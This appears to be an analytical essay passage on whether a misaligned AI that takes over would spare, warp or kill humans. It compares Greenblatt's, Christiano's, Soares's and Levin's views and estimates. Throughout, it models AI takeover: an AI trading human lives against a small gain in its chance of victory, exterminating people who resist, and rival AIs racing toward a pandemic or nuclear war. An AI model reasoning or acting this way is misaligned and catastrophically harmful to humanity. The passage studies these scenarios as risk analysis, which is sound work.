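Soares had mostly expected forms of caring to vary so widely that people would just end up dead. Christiano partly persuaded him that a misaligned AI might instead keep existing humans and warp them. Soares also began to consider that an AI might confine humans to a small region and ruin their civilisation by giving them too much power there too soon. But he still thought it much less natural for an AI to want to do right by people in an intuitively reasonable way than to want to grant their requests within a budget.

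Another participant said that, leaving aside any trades with distant civilisations, they had always expected warping. A more hopeful participant was willing to bet that even highly optimised versions of humans would still be people in the ways that mattered.

Soares's concession may not add many survivors, because people warped without their informed consent count as dead under Greenblatt's definition. Consent is also hard to judge when the AI controls the alternatives. Another of Greenblatt's readers pointed out that the AI could manoeuvre people into choosing between death, a modest biological life, and a life as software at 1,000 times the standard of living. Most would choose to become software, but the reader thought their consent would be ambiguous at best, and that most people with their current beliefs would consider becoming software closer to death than to survival. Greenblatt answered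 that a slightly kind AI could quite naturally follow a rule against scanning people who regard scanning as death, unless the AI had no better option.

### A common form of caring or a narrow target

The two sides disagree mainly about how common it is for a mind to respect the wishes of existing agents. Christiano and Greenblatt think a mind could easily come to respect them slightly. Soares, Habryka and Yudkowsky think this is one of a huge number of ways to care, and that an AI which cares about something will probably care in a different way.

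In the *Transcript* of a question-and-answer session for the podcast *Bankless*, Yudkowsky agrees that an AI would need to care about us only "by a very tiny fraction" to spare us. But, like Soares, he thinks that getting it to care that much is as hard as getting it to care completely. He compares this to a computer that runs Windows 11 for a tiny fraction of the time and an old operating system for the rest, where somebody still has to write all of Windows 11. The comparison works if caring about people properly is as complicated as Windows, but it is less convincing if the caring that people need to survive consists mostly of asking them what they want and not doing things to them that they hate.

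Greenblatt thinks an AI is reasonably likely to get a small preference of this kind even if its developers make no serious effort at alignment beyond what is good for business. A reader objected that alignment would then be fairly easy, because developers would only have to strengthen the preference. That may not be so simple, because they would first have to find it among the AI's other preferences and check that it was the right one. An AI can also care enough to give up a billionth of its resources for people without caring enough to leave them in charge.

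Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI could care about humanity in particular and about "the stuff that those creatures are trying to do", without developers having to list every human desire. They believe people could one day build such an AI, but not with today's methods, which they describe as growing AIs instead of crafting them. Such care is close to what Christiano means by kindness, although his argument requires only a faint version of it. Both sides could agree that one fairly compact aim would protect people and still disagree about whether training might produce it by accident.

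Human behaviour gives each side some support. The commenter who wrote about rewriting a culture observed that most people wouldn't take their friends apart and rebuild them to suit their own tastes, even with godlike power. But they might well do this to dogs, which breeders have already changed a great deal. The commenter expects AIs to care about humans the way people care about animals or cultures, rather than friends. The commenter's reason is that people have spent a very long time pushing back against friends who treat them badly, and no known training method gives an AI nearly as much correction.

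On the other hand, humans, unlike dogs, can object to a breeding plan in words, and Christiano's argument is about creatures who can. Developers also train language models largely to respond to what people ask for, which is more like dealing with a friend than breeding a dog. But a chatbot that ignores its users loses them, and an AI ruler without rivals wouldn't have that reason to listen. Carlsmith hopes humans will be nice to creatures with other values, but he doesn't claim that his idea of niceness is so natural that many kinds of agent would arrive at it.

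### A valley whose people disagree

In a hypothetical case, an AI ruler keeps 100 people in a valley and wants to help them. Sixty want to go on living as they do now. Thirty want the AI to redesign their minds. The other ten also want to stay as they are, but they care most that nobody in the valley has a redesigned mind.

The kind of helper Christiano describes would ask the 100 people what they want. It couldn't satisfy everyone, because the thirty and the ten want conflicting things. But it would learn that seventy people would hate to have their minds redesigned, and would leave those minds alone. It might redesign the thirty, or refuse because it thought they would regret it. Either way, all 100 would survive, and some would be disappointed.

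Carlsmith would call the ten's wish a "meddling preference", because it concerns what other people do with their own lives. Liberal societies give such wishes little weight. He admits it can be very hard to say where one person's business ends and another's begins, and that a nice agent needs some way to balance people who want different things. He rejects simply adding up everyone's preferences, partly because some people are sadists.

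The kind of AI that Soares and Habryka fear might also try to help, but judge its success by the number of satisfied people at the end.

| What the AI does | Satisfied people afterwards |
|---|---|
| Redesigns nobody | 70 |
| Redesigns the thirty | 90 |
| Redesigns the thirty and changes the ten so that they no longer mind | 100 |
| Changes everyone so that they want only what they already have | 100 |
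| Replaces everyone with 1,000 creatures that are easy to please | 1,000 |

By this measure, the best plan kills everybody. If the AI counted only the original 100 people, it would have no reason to replace them, but it would still do best by changing what some of them wanted. If it also counted only the wishes they had before it acted, it would gain nothing by changing their minds against their will. It would do best by redesigning the thirty and putting up with ten unhappy people, much as Christiano's helper might.

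The dangerous AI would therefore become fairly safe if it had to count only these people and go by the wishes they started with. Both restrictions are easy to state, which supports Christiano's view that the target isn't so narrow. But the second works badly over a long period. A century later, the AI would still be enforcing the original wishes of people who might all have died or changed their minds, as in the example of an AI that governs by the values of the 2020s.

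To avoid this, the AI would have to take account of people's new wishes except the ones it had caused. That is much harder, because an AI that ran the valley's farms, schools and hospitals would influence nearly every change of mind. An AI that managed only the easy part might keep all 100 people alive and never do anything they objected to, yet gradually turn their descendants into creatures that suited it better.

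## Deaths before the AI is secure, and published estimates

An AI that would leave people alone once it ruled the world might kill most of them while taking power. If it does not show mercy until it is secure, it can spare only those who survive the struggle. This doesn't refute the argument from security, but it limits how many people the AI could save.

### A weak preference during a struggle

Once an AI has won, sparing humans takes a tiny share of its resources. While it is still fighting, sparing them may lower its chance of winning, and a weak preference counts for very little against that. Suppose an AI values victory at 1 and humanity's survival at w, and killing everyone would raise its chance of victory from p to p + d. If people would otherwise survive whoever won, the AI can expect p + w by sparing them and p + d by killing them. It therefore kills them whenever

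d > w.

If w is a millionth, the AI would kill eight billion people to raise its chance of victory from 90% to 90.001%. If it won without killing them, it would give up a billionth of everything it owned to keep them alive.

Greenblatt reaches a similar conclusion in Redwood Research's notes on takeover deaths. He doesn't expect very small motives to reduce killing much during a takeover, though an AI with human survival among its top priorities might kill far fewer people. He also asks whether an AI would gain much by killing 90% of people instead of 30%, but it wouldn't need to gain much. If the AI in the example cares equally about every life, it values the extra 60% at six ten-millionths of a successful takeover, so it would kill them to raise its chance of success by one in a million.

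Killing people during a struggle often doesn't help the AI, and this protects them. In the AI 2027 scenario, the AIs build up power gradually. Greenblatt points out that killing people earlier would have risked a stronger response, and that when the AIs did kill nearly everyone, it made almost no difference to their prospects. A weak concern for humans might have been enough to stop them from doing so.

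Greenblatt also found some reassurance in human coups, which usually kill only a small fraction of a country's people. Several readers objected that coup leaders want people to rule over, and avoid massacres partly because other countries would impose sanctions, whereas an AI need not care about either. Greenblatt accepted that mass killing might help an AI more than it helps human plotters, but noted that rulers who live off mineral wealth don't need many citizens either. The comparison seems reasonable for an AI that still relies on people to run its power stations, but it gets weaker as robots take over more jobs.

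### How long the danger lasts

A weaker AI may kill more people than a stronger one. People could still threaten an AI only slightly more capable than humanity by launching missiles, sabotaging its machines or building a competitor, and it may have no nonlethal way to stop them. A far more capable AI could stop them without killing anybody. One reader of Greenblatt's notes thought that people would plausibly survive a takeover only if a single AI improved so fast that it could leave them alive with hardly any effort.

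How long the AI depends on people also matters. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of the evaluator METR and Timothy B. Lee of the publication Understanding AI disagree about when AI systems could survive and multiply if every human died. Cotra thinks this is nearly imminent, while Lee thinks it might never happen. An AI that can't survive without human workers has a strong reason not to kill them all. The most dangerous period may therefore be when the AI no longer needs people but they can still hurt it. If robots that can run an economy arrive while AI is only slightly more capable than people, this period could last for years. If they arrive later, the AI may already be too powerful to need to kill anyone.

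Greenblatt thinks mass killing is more likely with many rogue AIs, because one of them may benefit from it even if the rest would not. Failed attempts to seize power could also kill many people. If five AIs each make an attempt with a 10% chance of causing a deadly pandemic, the chance of at least one pandemic is 41%. A reader replied that the power of the leading AI matters more than the number of AIs. Another feared that an AI expecting a rival to strike first would choose a quick, risky plan, such as provoking a nuclear war. Greenblatt guesses that such a war would kill less than a quarter of humanity, and sees no strong argument that a nuclear winter would kill far more.

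The killing might continue after the takeover. If people could still cause the AI some trouble, it would not yet be a hegemon in the full sense, and exterminating most of them might make its hold on power slightly safer.

How many people an AI ruler could spare therefore depends on how it came to power. It might have killed hardly anyone if it overtook everybody within weeks, but few people might be left if it emerged from a ten-year war among AIs. Greenblatt adds that measures that don't ultimately prevent a takeover could still reduce deaths along the way.

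### Greenblatt's estimate, step by step

In 2025, Greenblatt estimated how many of the people now alive would die if misaligned AIs took over. He describes his notes as "pretty low-effort", and every number in them is a guess.

He begins with industrial expansion, which would kill everyone if the AIs had no motive to prevent it. He thinks they are about 85% likely to have at least a small motive, either because they care about humans or because someone else, such as a distant civilisation, would reward them for keeping humans alive. But he sees a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough, because the AIs were impatient, or stuck in a race, or bad at pursuing tiny aims. That leaves

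0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68,

or about a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough. He also sees a 30% chance of a much stronger motive, worth more than a thousandth, which would probably overcome these obstacles. This lowers the chance of failure from 20% to about 15%, and raises the 68% to about 72%. Some AIs might not want to expand quickly at all, which helps a little more.

Greenblatt estimates a 25% chance that expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. Greenblatt's expected death toll from expansion is about 30% of people. Extinction accounts for 15 percentage points of this, cases in which most people die but some survive add about 7, and cases with fewer deaths add about 7 more.

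An AI might also actively want to kill people, or to do something to them that amounts to killing them. Training makes humans very prominent to an AI, so it might acquire peculiar preferences about them. Someone might also pay it to carry out a threat. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely, partly because an AI that reflected on its aims would probably end up caring about something less specific than what happens to the people now alive. He estimates an 8% chance that this causes many deaths and a 4% chance that it causes extinction.

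If expansion does not wipe out humanity, Greenblatt expects the takeover itself to kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of extinction.

If the three dangers are independent, humanity escapes extinction with a probability of

0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95 ≈ 0.78.

The chance of extinction is then about 22%, which is close to Greenblatt's rounder figure of 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, so the average is

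0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51,

or about half of everyone alive. He imagined most of these deaths happening within a few years of the takeover, though his figure for extinction covers 300 years.

In a later comment under the notes from Redwood Research, Greenblatt gave a somewhat higher estimate, about 35%, for the chance that expansion would kill more than half of humanity or do something equally bad to them. He thought an AI was about 35% likely to care enough, for its own reasons, to give up a ten-billionth of its resources for humans. He also thought trade was about 75% likely to give it sufficient reason to do so, provided that the AI cared about such trades and nobody offered more for a different outcome.

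### The same estimate without rivals

Greenblatt did not calculate how much better people would do under a hegemon, but his original numbers allow a rough illustration. It assumes that security removes every reason a small motive to protect humans might fail. This is optimistic, because only the industrial race depends on having rivals, and a hegemon could still be impatient or neglect tiny aims. Under this assumption, every AI with such a motive protects humans from its industry, and the 15% of AIs without one kill everybody. Active motives to kill stay the same, as do deaths during the takeover, which happen before the AI is secure.

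On these assumptions, the chance of extinction stays at about 22%, because the 15% of AIs with no motive are enough to account for all the extinctions that Greenblatt expects from expansion. Average deaths fall from about 50% to about 41% of humanity, so security would save more than 700 million people on average. If rivalry caused only a third of the failures, security would save fewer than 300 million.

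The result depends much more on how many AIs have a motive. The argument from security is about an AI's own concern for humans, and Greenblatt later put the chance that this concern is strong enough at only 35%. Another reader put the chance of any sufficient motive at no more than 10 to 15%, with only about 1% for the AI's own concern and most of the rest for trade with aliens. The table changes only the chance of a motive.

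| Chance that the AI has a motive to spare humans | Extinction under a hegemon | Average deaths under a hegemon | Cases in which security could make a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% (Greenblatt's original figure) | 22% | 41% | 13% |
| 35% (the AI's own concern only) | 68% | 76% | 5% |
| 12% (the sceptical reader) | 89% | 92% | 2% |

The last column is the chance of a motive multiplied by the 15% chance that the motive would otherwise fail. Someone who doubts that AIs will care about humans should therefore think it matters less whether the winner has rivals.

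### Why other estimates differ

Christiano's guesses from 2023 give a total close to Greenblatt's. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% and the chance that most humans die because of one at 11%, which implies that a takeover would kill most people about half the time. He warned that his percentages had only "0.5 significant figures" and that he might say 33% one day and 66% another. He thinks these deaths would most likely result from conflict between AIs. If he is right, a hegemon could prevent many of them, but only if it won before the fighting had killed most people.

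Soares is much more confident that people would die, though he gives no comparable number. In a reply to Greenblatt, he repeated his view that an AI with a weak preference about humans could probably satisfy it better with something other than the people who already exist. He also doubted that AIs would sell backups of people to aliens, and expected most versions of that plan to involve something most people would call death. But he accepts that humanity might end up as something like zoo animals. He and Greenblatt therefore disagree mainly about whether an AI's concern would apply to existing people, and partly about what counts as dying.

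John Clark Levin, who writes about AI on LessWrong, expects either relatively few deaths or something close to extinction. In notes posted in 2026, he gave a 29% chance that superintelligence kills everyone or leaves only a tiny fraction of humanity in something like a zoo. He gave an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. These figures include futures without a takeover. If there is a takeover, he expects about 89% of people to die.

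Levin doesn't show how he got 89%, but it matches the average over only those cases in which more than 1% of people die, if half of humanity dies in the intermediate ones:

(0.29 + 0.08 × 0.5) / 0.37 ≈ 0.89.

On this reading, he assumes that every AI takeover kills at least 1% of people. If his forecast included another 10 percentage points for takeovers that kill fewer, the average death toll from a takeover would be about 70% of people.

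He gives several reasons to expect extremes. People who saw that the oceans were about to boil would fight back, and the AI would then have a reason to exterminate them. Societies also tend to limit the damage from a disaster until their defences collapse, as when a pandemic overwhelms hospitals and deaths suddenly multiply. And roughly half of fatal airliner accidents kill everyone on board, because few combinations of speed and angle kill only some of the passengers.

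Resistance is the most convincing of these. If people can still endanger the AI when its industry starts to threaten them, the struggle isn't over, and a weak preference will not protect them. This doesn't apply to an AI so far ahead that it can ignore resistance. The airliner comparison is weaker, because an airliner's passengers all crash at once. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that humans are widely dispersed and live in different circumstances, so even an unprecedented global disaster would not automatically kill everyone. Another participant in these discussions expected deaths to cluster around a billion, perhaps from a war, severe environmental damage, or a massacre that slightly improved an AI's hold on power. A war that killed the same share of people as the Second World War would kill about 300 million today.

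Levin also doubts that a rogue AI would calculate as carefully as Greenblatt assumes. He says that when today's AIs defy people, they have usually slipped into a hallucinatory or consciously malicious persona. An AI like that might kill everyone even if sparing them would take only a weak preference and a billionth of its resources.

| | Deaths if AIs take over | Extinction if AIs take over | What the estimate mainly depends on |
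|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | About 50% of people on average | About 25% | Whether the AIs have any motive to spare humans |
| Christiano | About a 50% chance that most people die | No separate figure | Whether AIs fight each other |
| Levin | About 89% of people on average | About 78%, counting a tiny remnant in captivity as extinction | Whether people can resist before the AI is secure |
| Soares | Nearly everyone | No figure | Whether the AI's concern applies to existing people |

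Levin's 78% is 29 divided by 37, on the same reading of his forecast.

### Estimates from 2026

Most newer estimates instead combine the chance of a takeover with what would happen after it. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results of a May and June 2026 survey on AI-related catastrophes that kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe at 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. Assuming slow progress, the 2100 figure was 2%. The question also covered catastrophes without a takeover, such as those caused by people using AI as a weapon. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to act before deaths reached 10% of humanity.

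AI safety specialists tend to give higher numbers. In a February 2026 survey of 59 leaders in the field, the median estimate for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. That figure combines two very different outcomes for people now alive, and one respondent put extinction alone below 10%. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, thinks human extinction within the next decade is more than 10% likely.

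Dividing Hubinger's figure by the chance of a takeover makes it comparable to Greenblatt's. Another safety researcher, who mostly agrees with Greenblatt's notes, put that chance at about 35% over the next ten years. If all of Hubinger's 10% came from takeovers, extinction would then be about 29% likely after a takeover, slightly above Greenblatt's 25%. If a takeover were only 20% likely, extinction would be 50% likely after one.
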